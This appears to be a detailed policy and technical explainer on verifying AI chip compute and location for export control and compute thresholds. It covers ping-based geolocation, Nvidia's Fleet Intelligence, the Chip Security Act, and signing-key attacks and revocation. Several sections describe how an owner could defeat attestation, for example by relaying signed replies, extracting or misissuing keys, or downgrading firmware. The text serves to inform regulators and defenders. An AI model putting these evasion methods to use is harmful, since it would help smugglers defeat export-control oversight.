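Suppose the counters show 38% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, plus or minus two percentage points, and sales records suggest that the company owns 200 chips beyond the 10,000 that attested. The low end assumes 36% utilisation and no work on the missing chips, which gives 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The high end assumes 40%, plus 200 chips working on the same model at peak speed for 30 days, which gives 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier should report this range, state the number format, and list the missing chips separately so that readers can see how much of the range they account for.

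Adding up the worst cases guards against a company that stays under a threshold by pushing every uncertain figure in the same direction, a deliberate bias that averaging does not remove. This may be stricter than random errors alone require, since independent ones partly cancel out over thousands of chips.

A range that lies wholly below the threshold supports the company's claim. This range includes 10^25, so the regulator should not accept a declaration that the model is below the threshold. Finding the 200 chips would lower the top of the range only to 1.04 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold. The company would also have to show that utilisation was below 38.6%, either with a more precise reading or with outside evidence such as the site's power use.

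## Reporting where chips are

Larkfield reports that its 8,000 H100s are in Johor, Malaysia. An American export official would check that entry first, because smugglers often import chips legally into Southeast Asia and then send them on to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China this way or by other illegal routes in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it.

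A GPU has no location sensor, so it can't sign its location the way it signs its firmware hashes. But the verifier can time how long the chip takes to answer a challenge. This combines the chip's attested identity with a time the verifier measures on its own clock.

### Timing a signed reply

The method needs a *landmark*, which is a trusted server at a known place. Suppose the regulator runs one in Singapore, just across the strait from Johor. The landmark sends a nonce to one of Larkfield's chips and starts its clock. The chip signs a reply containing the nonce, and the landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

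maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If a chip's reply arrives one millisecond after a message is sent to it, the chip is at most 150 km from the sender, because the signal had to go there and back. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to about 100 km. A regulator that suspects cheating should still use 150 km, since a radio link carries signals at almost the full speed of light.

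Malaysia is an easy case because it is far from China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 17 milliseconds to go there and back. Even for Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, the round trip needs about 13. A chip that returns a signed reply to Singapore within ten milliseconds therefore cannot be in China.

Timing would also expose anyone in Johor who relayed the nonce to real servers in Shenzhen, because the signed reply could not come back in under 17 milliseconds.

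The method fails if a smuggler has extracted the chip's key, because a laptop in Johor could then sign the reply at once. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

### Why a slow reply proves little

If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 km, which includes both Johor and Shenzhen. The reply may have been slow because the network was congested, the signal took a roundabout route, the chip was busy, or Larkfield held the reply back. An owner can slow a signal down but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near, while a slow one is very weak evidence that it is far away.

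Several landmarks can narrow the area, because each reply's delay limits the chip to a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. The verifier should treat each delay only as an upper limit on distance. Some systems instead assume that a longer delay means a greater distance and estimate a position from the pattern of delays. An owner could shift that estimate by delaying some replies more than others.

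The time the chip takes to sign also adds to the maximum distance. Five milliseconds of signing adds 750 km. The verifier can subtract the signing time only if it is sure that nobody can make the chip sign faster.

The time a chip takes to sign its reply matters little in Johor but a great deal in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A landmark in Hanoi would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out China, which leaves almost no time for signing. Timing also can't show whether Larkfield's chips are in Johor or across the strait. If a licence names one building in Johor, an inspector would need to confirm that the chips are there.

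### Cost and accuracy of the alternatives

Satellite positioning is much more precise, but it doesn't suit data centres. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't penetrate the walls and that an attacker can fake them. Coordinates from a GPS receiver would also reach the regulator through Larkfield's own equipment. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes timing instead because it is harder to fake and, though less precise, still precise enough for export control.

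The most thorough comparison is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It covers visits by inspectors, video inspections, chips sent in by post, inventory software and three kinds of geolocation: satellite positioning, clues from the networks a chip connects to, and timed replies ("ping-based" verification). Feldgoise told Tavenner that only visits and timed replies currently meet all four criteria. The others are not secure enough, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify.

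Network clues are weak evidence of where chips are. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, whose export to China the United States restricts, on internet addresses registered to locations in China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports Lava's warning that the GPUs could be elsewhere, with their traffic routed through China. A smuggler could likewise route traffic through Johor to make chips in Shenzhen appear to be there.

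CSET simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare costs, and visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. This result is robust within the model, but the detection rates are assumptions because no regulator has yet run timed checks across an exported fleet. CSET describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

IAPS has produced two rougher estimates. In an early proposal, it estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is 0.5% of the value of the servers in the New York smuggling case. Rented servers might cost less, since a demonstration with H100s used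 Google's cloud.

### Leads for inspectors

CSET expects location checks to help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but it warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. A failed check is only a lead, because chips that are where they should be can also fail. Suppose smugglers have diverted 200 of 100,000 exported chips and all 200 fail the check. If 1% of the other chips also fail because of repairs or poor connections, the verifier will have a list of about 1,200 chips, of which only about one in six is in the wrong place.

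Repeating the location check would shorten the list of chips to investigate, because a network fault usually clears up within hours, whereas a smuggled chip keeps failing. Inspectors could then visit the sites where many chips had failed for a week. Moving a server to another country and back takes days, so a daily check would leave little opportunity to move one unnoticed.

A chip's location is useful only if the verifier also knows where the chip is supposed to be. That information comes from sales contracts and export licences, and it goes out of date when somebody resells the chip. CSET therefore recommends that a single body keep track of every chip's intended location through every resale. That body could be BIS (the American export-licensing agency), the chip designer or a trusted third party. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts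 of interest.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, field by field

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a working location service for exported chips. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as optional monitoring software that customers install themselves. A program called an agent runs on the customer's server and sends data to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can view its whole fleet.

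| Information | Where it comes from | Does the GPU sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | The GPU, with certificates that lead to Nvidia's root key | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips |
| Firmware and configuration | The GPU | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips |
| Power, temperature and utilisation | The agent on the operator's server | No |
| Errors, memory and network readings | The agent on the operator's server | No |
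| Site, or "compute zone" | The operator's enrolment of its servers | No |
| Estimated country | Nvidia's inference from network delay | No |

Nvidia says its attestation service checks the signed entries daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence also monitors Hopper chips such as the H100, but it doesn't attest them. Larkfield's 8,000 chips would therefore appear on the dashboard without a signature, although an H100 can sign a report when a verifier requests one by other means.

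Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects. This may reassure an operator who fears spying, but the operator could still run an altered copy.

The GPU does not sign the location estimate. Nvidia's announcements describe zones as groups of servers "enrolled" in the same place, so the customer declares the zone. The overview of Nvidia's documentation covers inventory, integrity and health but gives no method for finding a location, though press reports describe one. According to an Nvidia official in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, the software uses the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* adds that the software combines this delay with attestation data to infer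 the country.

How much that combination proves depends on whether the GPU or the agent replies to Nvidia's server. If the GPU signs the timed reply, the delay sets a maximum distance to the GPU. If the agent replies and the GPU's signed report arrives separately, the delay sets a maximum distance only to the machine running the agent. Larkfield could then keep that machine in Johor and have it forward validly signed reports from GPUs in Shenzhen.

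Nvidia's announcements do not make clear which design it uses. Until the company publishes the method, a verifier should treat the estimated country as telemetry, even when it appears beside a signed identity. For Hopper chips, the estimate is telemetry whichever design Nvidia uses.

### The requirement for overseas cloud providers

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence would no longer be optional for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. The announcement came three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced a public Senate hearing on export controls. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that these companies must disclose where their products are for US government audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang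 faces lawmakers* says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also continue what it calls "post-shipment verifications at customer sites". On these visits, an inspector can compare the machines in the building with the list on the dashboard. An inspector who brought a landmark server could also request a timed signature from each GPU over a short cable, which would expose dummies and relays.

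The new requirement will mostly affect companies that intend to keep their chips. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. Such a company might never install the agent. Nvidia could notice the unenrolled chips only by comparing the enrolled GPUs with its sales records, and it would then need some way to act. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalties.

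Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, since it earns money from the customers it would have to report. Commerce Department auditors would rely on Nvidia's servers, method and records of who bought what. An independent operator, as CSET proposes, would remove at least the reliance on Nvidia's servers.

### What the Chip Security Act would accept

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of representatives introduced a matching House bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. The bill would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

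The committee's definition of a security mechanism, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), covers much more than timed replies. It includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and gives periodic on-site audits or inventories as one example. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, lists facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals. Infobae's account of the same report makes clear that these attestations are companies' sworn statements, so the law could accept self-reported data as its security mechanism.

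Much would therefore depend on the Commerce Department. The committee's text calls for a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip, as far as practicable with the techniques available when the law takes effect. The department could reasonably decide that a sworn statement is not reliable verification. Rehman reads the text as letting the department choose the mechanism, while the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says the companies would choose it and the department could demand an additional one.

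After a reasonable time for checks and repairs, companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination. They would also have to report signs of tampering or faked signals. This duty suits timing checks, which can confirm that a chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because a slow reply would lead to an enquiry without counting as proof of smuggling.

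Rehman, who writes as a lay reader of the bill, objects that it calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require random ones. This is a serious weakness, because a company that knows the date of an audit can borrow servers or build dummies in time for it. Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The committee's version gives the department a year to require mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill. Stronger mechanisms would wait for a study due two years after enactment, and the department would then have up to two more years to decide whether to require them. The department may keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but the bill doesn't oblige it to, and without that record nobody would have a complete list of the chips that ought to reply.

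The bill is close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval the negotiators needed, had agreed on 3 December to include it. People familiar with the talks told her that the text had changed little and that Congress could release the defence bill within days. Both chambers must still pass the defence bill, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century. If the president signs it in December and the one-year deadline stays in the text, exported chips will need a mechanism by December 2027.

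According to Eastland, the law would require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". Inventory software is one of the methods that CSET judged insufficiently secure. A company could therefore comply by using a tool that a determined smuggler could deceive, unless the department sets a higher standard.

### The dispute over feasibility

The bill's sponsors said in May 2025 that the necessary technology already existed. Around that time Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips across its data centres. The demonstration with H100s also supports the sponsors' claim. But Google owns both the chips and the buildings, so it has no reason to deceive itself. The demonstration had a willing operator, so it doesn't show what a smuggler could do to evade tracking.

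The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025 it had joined other trade bodies in asking Congress to review technical feasibility before any legislation, and had called the requirements burdensome. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale because chips sit inside devices and servers, often in opaque surroundings. This is a good objection to tracking through network addresses or inventory lists, but a weaker one to a timed signature, because the signature comes from the chip itself, whatever equipment surrounds it.

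Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia takes a different view in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had reacted to the proposed measures with "yeah, of course we can do this", but that Nvidia never put anything in writing. Foster has a stake in the bill, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

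Nvidia's announcement two and a half weeks later is better evidence than the conversation. Nvidia can hardly claim that locating chips is infeasible when it requires foreign customers to use its software, Fleet Intelligence, to verify where their chips are. But the method is still open to the charge that it is untested, because nobody has shown that the software can locate a chip whose owner wants to hide it.

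Some of the opposition concerns trust rather than engineering. Nvidia fears that overseas customers will avoid chips they suspect of containing tracking devices or hidden controls, and Chinese officials have already voiced that suspicion. The bill does not require a kill switch or any geofencing mechanism that may hinder a chip, according to a clause quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill. The law would help the government find a smuggled chip but not disable it. Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting.

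The sponsors and the industry could both be right, because a check can be feasible for honest operators and still fail to catch smugglers. CSET proposes a testing period in which companies try their preferred methods before BIS decides whether to mandate one. The test would be more informative if BIS also paid some operators to move chips without permission and try to pass the checks.

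## Who makes, holds and revokes the signing keys

A timed reply from Johor, a firmware report or a signed count of operations is evidence about one of Larkfield's chips only if no other machine holds that chip's key. Different people have a chance to copy or misuse the key at each stage, from the chip's manufacture to its disposal.

### The life of a key

A signing key starts as a random secret. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says that Nvidia fuses one into each GPU. The chip can generate this secret itself, or factory equipment can generate it and write it into the chip. In the second case, a copy exists outside the chip, at least briefly, and nobody can tell from the finished chip whether someone kept it.

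AMD may well keep such copies. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that each AMD server processor derives its signing key from its firmware version and a secret unique to the chip. Verifiers download the matching certificate from AMD's online service, so AMD must know the public key for each chip under each firmware version, including versions released long after the chip left the factory. The simplest way to do that is to store every chip's secret, or something derived from it. Anyone who broke into such a store could forge signatures for a whole product line.

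The vendor then certifies the key through its *certificate authority*, the system that holds the vendor's root key and issues certificates. Whoever controls this system can certify any key, even one that is not in a chip.

The chip's firmware controls what the chip signs, so a flaw in the firmware can produce a false statement with a valid signature. AMD also offers cloud companies an alternative signing key. According to the security company enclaive, this key is derived from a seed AMD maintains for each cloud company, not from the chip's own secret. A signature made with this key shows which company's key was used but doesn't prove which chip signed, so a verifier that wants to count chips should insist on the chip-specific key.

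A retired chip still has its secret in its fuses, and its certificate may still be valid. Someone could use the old key to make the chip stand in for a missing one in a later count, so the verifier should remove retired chips from its own list.

| Stage | Who could copy or misuse the key | What the verifier must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The vendor's staff, the factory, or an intruder in their systems | Nobody has a copy they would misuse |
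| Placement in the chip | An owner with a laboratory or a way around the firmware | The chip's defences hold against this owner |
| Certification | The authority's staff, an intruder, or a government that can give the vendor orders | The vendor certifies only keys in real chips |
| Use | Anyone who can make the firmware sign a false statement | The signing firmware is sound |
| Revocation | A vendor that delays, or a reporter that blocks the query | The revocation list is complete and recent |
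| Retirement | Anyone who acquires the old chip | The verifier's list of chips in service is up to date |

### A stolen device key and a misused authority

Suppose Larkfield extracts the device key from one H100. It can then sign any statement as that chip, from any computer. It could copy the key to a hundred laptops, but they would all present the same identity, and a regulator that counts distinct identities would count them once. To pretend that 800 missing chips were present, Larkfield would have to extract 800 keys, so it must at some time have possessed 800 genuine chips.

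Now suppose that someone at Larkfield can issue certificates from Nvidia's certificate authority. He generates 800 new keys on a laptop and signs a certificate for each. Every key has its own identity and a valid chain up to Nvidia's root, so the regulator counts 800 chips that do not exist. Larkfield could send 800 real GPUs to Shenzhen and keep the laptop in Johor, where it would respond to attestation requests for the nonexistent chips and also pass the timing test.

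Counting identities limits copying, because each stolen key adds at most one false chip, but it can't limit misuse of the signing authority, which can create new identities with almost no effort. To find these false chips, the regulator needs a record that the authority can't alter, such as an independent count of the chips the factory produced.

A key shared by many machines is nearly as dangerous as a misused authority. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Secret, a blockchain network whose validators (the computers that process its transactions) all hold the same master key. The team found that taking the key from one machine exposed the whole network. The keys AMD issues for a whole cloud company carry a similar risk for all of that company's machines.

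If one device key leaks, the vendor can revoke that key's certificate, and only one chip is affected. But if the authority itself issued false certificates, and nobody can tell them from the true ones, the verifier must reject everything the authority signed. This happened on the web in 2011, when intruders at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped accepting any DigiNotar certificate, and the company went bankrupt. Its honest customers could buy new certificates from other authorities within days, but H100 owners could not do the same, because no other vendor can certify their chips.

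### The public record

No finding in the recent public record involves a misused vendor authority. All of them concern keys or reports on individual machines.

- In October 2025, with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel processors, forged valid processor attestations and passed Nvidia's GPU check while running work without protection; Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are out of scope.
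- In April 2026, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, disclosed that software alone, on a server whose host firmware the attacker controls, could open AMD's protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports, with no special equipment to buy; AMD issued firmware fixes.
- In May 2026, again with software alone and no need to open the machine, Shen and Qin published a way to extract the root seed of AMD's Milan processors and forge reports for any firmware version; AMD replied that it saw no need for action.
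- In September 2026, with brief physical access and $159 in parts, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, forged the attestation of a virtual machine on an Intel server; both vendors placed the attack outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

The vendors' advisories confirm these replies. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel leaves its earlier out-of-scope statement unchanged, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation.

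In the October 2025 attack, Chuang and colleagues did not steal a GPU key but presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if that GPU were in their own. Checks that bind a GPU to a processor are meant to prevent this, but they depend on software attested by the processor, and the team could forge that attestation. After such an attack, a regulator could still count genuine GPU identities and check GPU firmware, but it could no longer rely on the metering program or on any claim that the program was supervising those GPUs.

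The root seed belongs to one processor and is not the master key of AMD's certificate authority, so the Milan attack gives an attacker one chip's identity at a time. It is more worrying than most single-chip failures because an attacker can repeat it in software across a fleet without opening a server.

Published costs are also a poor guide to what later attacks will cost. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, well over a hundred times what they spent. The $159 for the September attack excludes research and labour, but the team has released its designs, so later attackers can skip most of the research. A verifier should treat a published cost as the most an attacker would have to pay.

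### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

Vendors built confidential computing for servers mainly with cloud customers in mind. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes how a TEE separates three roles: the cloud company runs the chip, the vendor secures it, and the customer controls the data. The vendor relies on the cloud company's locks, guards and staff checks to keep attackers away from the hardware. Most cloud companies have good reason to maintain these protections, because a customer who discovered tampering would leave.

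The exclusion also has an engineering reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier design for personal computers used stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel gave up some of that strength. De Meulemeester and colleagues explain that in the server designs, the processor can confirm that data in memory is encrypted, but not that it is current. Restoring the missing checks for a terabyte of memory without slowing the machine too much is still a research problem. No vendor could honestly promise that a chip will withstand an owner who has a laboratory and several years to attack it.

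A cloud customer can often accept this. If Larkfield rented its chips from an unrelated cloud company, it would need help from that company or a corrupt technician to get at a server's memory. But Larkfield owns its machines. It controls the locks and guards that the vendor relies on, so they would keep the regulator out and let Larkfield's own engineers in. The regulator's main concern therefore has to be an attack that the vendor's threat model treats as unlikely.

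Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks that accept any machine with a trusted attestation, wherever it is and whoever owns it. The networks used attestation so that members would not have to trust the machines' owners, but the vendor had assumed that the owner was trustworthy. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government among the ways to reach a server. A state reporting on its own data centres could easily use all three.

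The vendor's threat model also determines which flaws it repairs. AMD treats the host's software as hostile, so it fixed the flaw that Schlüter and colleagues found. However, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack outside AMD's threat model that the company chose to mitigate anyway, as an extra layer of defence. A government that wanted to use attestation for compute reports could make protection against the machine's owner a condition of purchase, although the vendor would probably need a new generation of chips to meet it.

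### What a cheat still has to do

Many engineers who know this record well still defend attestation. *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), on the blog Unmitigated Risk, describes years of failures but argues that the technology is still valuable because it replaces assertions with claims that an outsider can check. The post cites Apple's cloud service for AI, where a user's device sends data only to machines whose measurements match a public log. Attackers would have to find a way around this check, though they may succeed.

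One dishonest employee can falsify a figure on a form in seconds. To falsify an attestation, Larkfield would need people with the right skills, time alone with the servers and a workable attack on that model of chip. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts the October 2025 attack at about 15 minutes. At that rate, one technician would need about 250 hours to extract keys from the processors of all 1,000 Larkfield servers. A company that owns 8,000 H100s could easily afford those wages. But the technician would have to open every server, and colleagues might notice and report it.

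The 250-hour figure also depends on the regulator counting processor identities. A stolen Intel key can sign forged reports for any machine, so if the regulator didn't count, Larkfield could use one key for all 1,000 servers and finish in 15 minutes.

Suppose that honest companies always pass and that one cheat in five would make the extra effort to forge an attestation. By Bayes' rule, a valid attestation then multiplies the odds that a company is honest by five, from 9:1 to 45:1, which raises the probability from 90% to almost 98%. A rival government would have the skills, time and buildings to forge one, so a valid attestation from it could leave the odds unchanged. The one-in-five figure is only an assumption, and it becomes less plausible each time someone publishes a cheaper attack.

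### When new firmware can restore trust

AMD designed its keys so that a firmware update can repair many failures. The chip starts from its root seed and hashes it repeatedly, producing a different value for each version number:

s(255) = root seed

s(v − 1) = H(s(v))

In simplified form, firmware version v receives the value s(v) and derives its signing key from it. Applying the hash function H to s(v) gives the previous version's value, s(v − 1). Nobody can feasibly reverse H, so version 20 can compute the values for versions 19, 18 and so on, but not for version 21.

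Suppose a flaw in version 20 lets Larkfield steal s(20). AMD then releases version 21, which receives s(21) and so has a new key. Larkfield can still forge reports for version 20 and every earlier one, but the regulator now rejects them all. Reinstalling version 20 would only let Larkfield steal the same value again. Shen and Qin explain that AMD introduced this scheme because its earlier processors signed with one permanent key, so an attacker could load old, flawed firmware, steal the key and claim to be running any version.

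Extracting the root seed, s(255), defeats the scheme because whoever has it can compute every other value, including those for versions AMD has not yet released. Larkfield already has the seed, so no update can help.

AMD's public reply, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), describes the first stage of the Milan attack as a legacy problem that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that isn't possible on modern firmware. That is accurate, but the machine's owner chooses the firmware, and Shen and Qin found that Milan's permanent start-up code doesn't stop anyone from going back to an old release. The owner could install an old release once, extract the seed and then forge reports for the newest release. The advisory doesn't mention the seed. When the researchers reported the extraction, AMD answered that it depended on a flaw already disclosed. The attack does begin with that flaw, but the forged reports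 would still pass as fully up to date. Unless a regulator trusts the owner, it should treat a Milan processor's attestation as no better than telemetry.

Firmware updates also cannot repair a fault in circuits or permanent memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors. Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 a researcher extracted a root key from the hardware fuses of Intel's Gemini Lake chips, which is also unrepairable. The remaining choices are to replace the chips, rely on the owner's honesty, or put the machines where the owner can't reach them unobserved.

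Shen and Qin suggest that future AMD chips could derive keys from the firmware's contents as well as its version number, much as the H100 does. AMD could then no longer deliberately return to an older version or ship several releases under one version number. The change would also leave existing Milan processors unchanged.

### The wait before verifiers refuse old versions

Even a good fix protects the regulator only once the regulator starts refusing the old version, which can take months. Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw they found to AMD in August 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD's advisory *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, published on 14 April 2026, lists fixes for its main server processors dated between 26 November and 15 December 2025, and the minimum firmware versions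 that a verifier should require.

A regulator that learned of the flaw from the advisory would have accepted vulnerable machines for about eight months after AMD learned of it. If it then gave operators 90 days to update, it would have begun refusing old versions in July 2026, eleven months after the flaw was reported. Vendors keep flaws secret from attackers while they prepare fixes, but they could tell a regulator in confidence, so that it could raise its minimum version soon after each fix came out.

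The regulator can't always insist on the newest firmware, because operators may not be able to get it. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026) reports on Mior, an attack made public in November 2026, in which a host that controls a server's BIOS (its start-up firmware) and its hypervisor can fake AMD's signed report. AMD dates one part of the fix to 12 August, but planned to give the rest only in December to server makers, who must then adapt it for each model. In November, a regulator would have had to either refuse unpatched machines, punishing honest companies for their suppliers' timetable, or accept them and treat their reports as weaker evidence.

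Vendors' checking services can be even slower. Unmitigated Risk notes that in 2022, vulnerable Intel platforms kept a "trusted" status for months after researchers disclosed the flaws. A vendor's service has to suit all its customers, many of whom would rather accept some risk than have their machines refused. The regulator should set and announce its own deadline for each flaw, whatever status the vendor reports.

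### Revoking a key that nobody knows is stolen

AMD publishes a revocation list that verifiers can download with its certificates. A vendor must know that a key has leaked before it can list it, and the signatures don't reveal a leak because a copied key produces exactly the same ones as the original. If Larkfield stole the key, it wouldn't report the theft. The regulator might notice if responses under one identity came from two distant places at almost the same moment, or if two reports from the same chip contradicted each other, but a careful cheat would avoid both.

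Vendors therefore tend to decide whether to revoke keys for a whole class of chips at once. After the Milan finding, AMD could have revoked the certificates of every Milan processor, although most of their owners had done nothing wrong and had no other way to attest. A vendor would understandably hesitate to disable a feature it had sold. The regulator can refuse attestations from the whole class in compute reports without the vendor's agreement, while cloud customers go on using them.

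When a key is revoked, the regulator must also decide whether to keep trusting reports it has already accepted. A signature made before the key was stolen is still good evidence, but the signature alone doesn't show when the chip made it. The regulator can establish the date from its own records, because it chose the nonce and logged the reply. It must then determine when the theft first became possible. In 2021 AMD disclosed the flaw that makes the Milan attack possible, so the regulator can't treat a Milan attestation made since then as safe merely because it predates the May 2026 paper.

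A government in a treaty could abuse revocation by ordering a vendor in its territory to revoke the certificates of a rival's chips. The rival would then appear unable to prove its compliance. Treaty partners could agree to disregard any revocation without a documented technical reason.

### Sharing the power to certify

If one organisation can certify chips alone, it can misuse that authority. With a *threshold signature*, several parties each hold a share of the signing key, and a certificate is valid only if enough of them take part. For example, the vendor, two governments, the factory's auditor and a treaty body could each hold one of five shares, with any three able to sign. The vendor could then certify a phantom chip only with the help of two other parties. But any three parties could also block genuine chips by refusing to sign, so rival governments would have to choose carefully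 how many shares to require.

The signers also need evidence that each chip exists, or they would just be approving the vendor's list. They could require an inspector to connect to every chip, or to a random sample, before the chips leave the factory. A public log of certificates would also help, because outsiders could compare the number issued with the number of chips sold.

Unmitigated Risk describes another safeguard, running the certificate authority's own software on attesting hardware. If the software is open source and anyone can reproduce the build, outsiders can check what the authority is running without waiting for an annual audit. The hardware should come from a different vendor, or the authority would in effect be vouching for itself.

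A regulator can do much of this without the vendor. When Larkfield installs its servers, an inspector could record the device key of every GPU, and the regulator would then accept only those 8,000 keys. A phantom certified later would not be on the list, even if its certificate were valid. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain networks are adopting a similar list of processors in secure places, or checks that a machine is in a trusted cloud. The list would not help if Nvidia or its factory had kept copies of the secrets, and the inspector would have to be sure that the chips were genuine when recording their keys.

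### Replacing the algorithms

A large enough quantum computer could also work out private signing keys from public ones. AMD's attestation keys use elliptic-curve signatures, which are vulnerable to this attack. Because certificates contain public keys, the computer's owner could forge a vendor's root signature without physical access to a chip and certify any number of phantom chips. All vendors still using elliptic-curve signatures would be compromised at the same time.

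In 2024 NIST, the American standards institute, published replacement signature schemes that researchers expect to withstand quantum computers. One of them, ML-DSA, produces signatures of about 3,300 bytes at its middle security level, compared with 96 bytes for the type AMD uses now. A server can easily send the longer signature, but the small protected processor inside a chip may have little memory for computing it.

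AMD's chain of hashed seeds would need less change, because quantum computers are much less effective against hash functions. In principle, a firmware update could derive a new kind of signing key from the old secret, and the vendor could certify that key under a new root. But if the chip's permanent start-up code checks firmware with an old signature method, anyone who could forge those signatures could load false firmware and reach any secrets the firmware can read. Fixing this would require new chips, because an update can't change the start-up code.

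During a change of signature algorithm, a chip could sign each report with both the old and the new one. The verifier must require both to be valid, because if it accepted either one, an attacker would need to break only the weaker algorithm.

The regulator should also protect its archive, because a forger with a quantum computer could produce attestations that appear to date from 2026. The regulator could hash the stored reports now, sign the hashes with a quantum-resistant algorithm and give copies to other parties. A report forged later would then match none of the hashes, even if its signature was valid.

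## The supply chain behind the signature

An inspector can record the device key of every GPU that Larkfield installs, and the regulator can then refuse all other keys. But many companies handle the chips before then. If one of them altered the circuit that hashes the firmware, a chip could sign false fingerprints with its own genuine key.

A verifier who accepts a chip's first signature therefore assumes that:

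1. The design does what its specification says. A flaw, accidental or deliberate, might let firmware run before the chip has hashed it.
2. The factory made that design. Someone with access to the production files could add a small circuit that reveals the fused secret on command.
3. Packaging and board assembly added nothing. An extra component on the board could disturb the chip's power supply at the moment it checks a signature.
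4. The delivered chip is the one the verifier enrolled, in the same condition. Someone could tamper with it on the way and deliver it with its original key.

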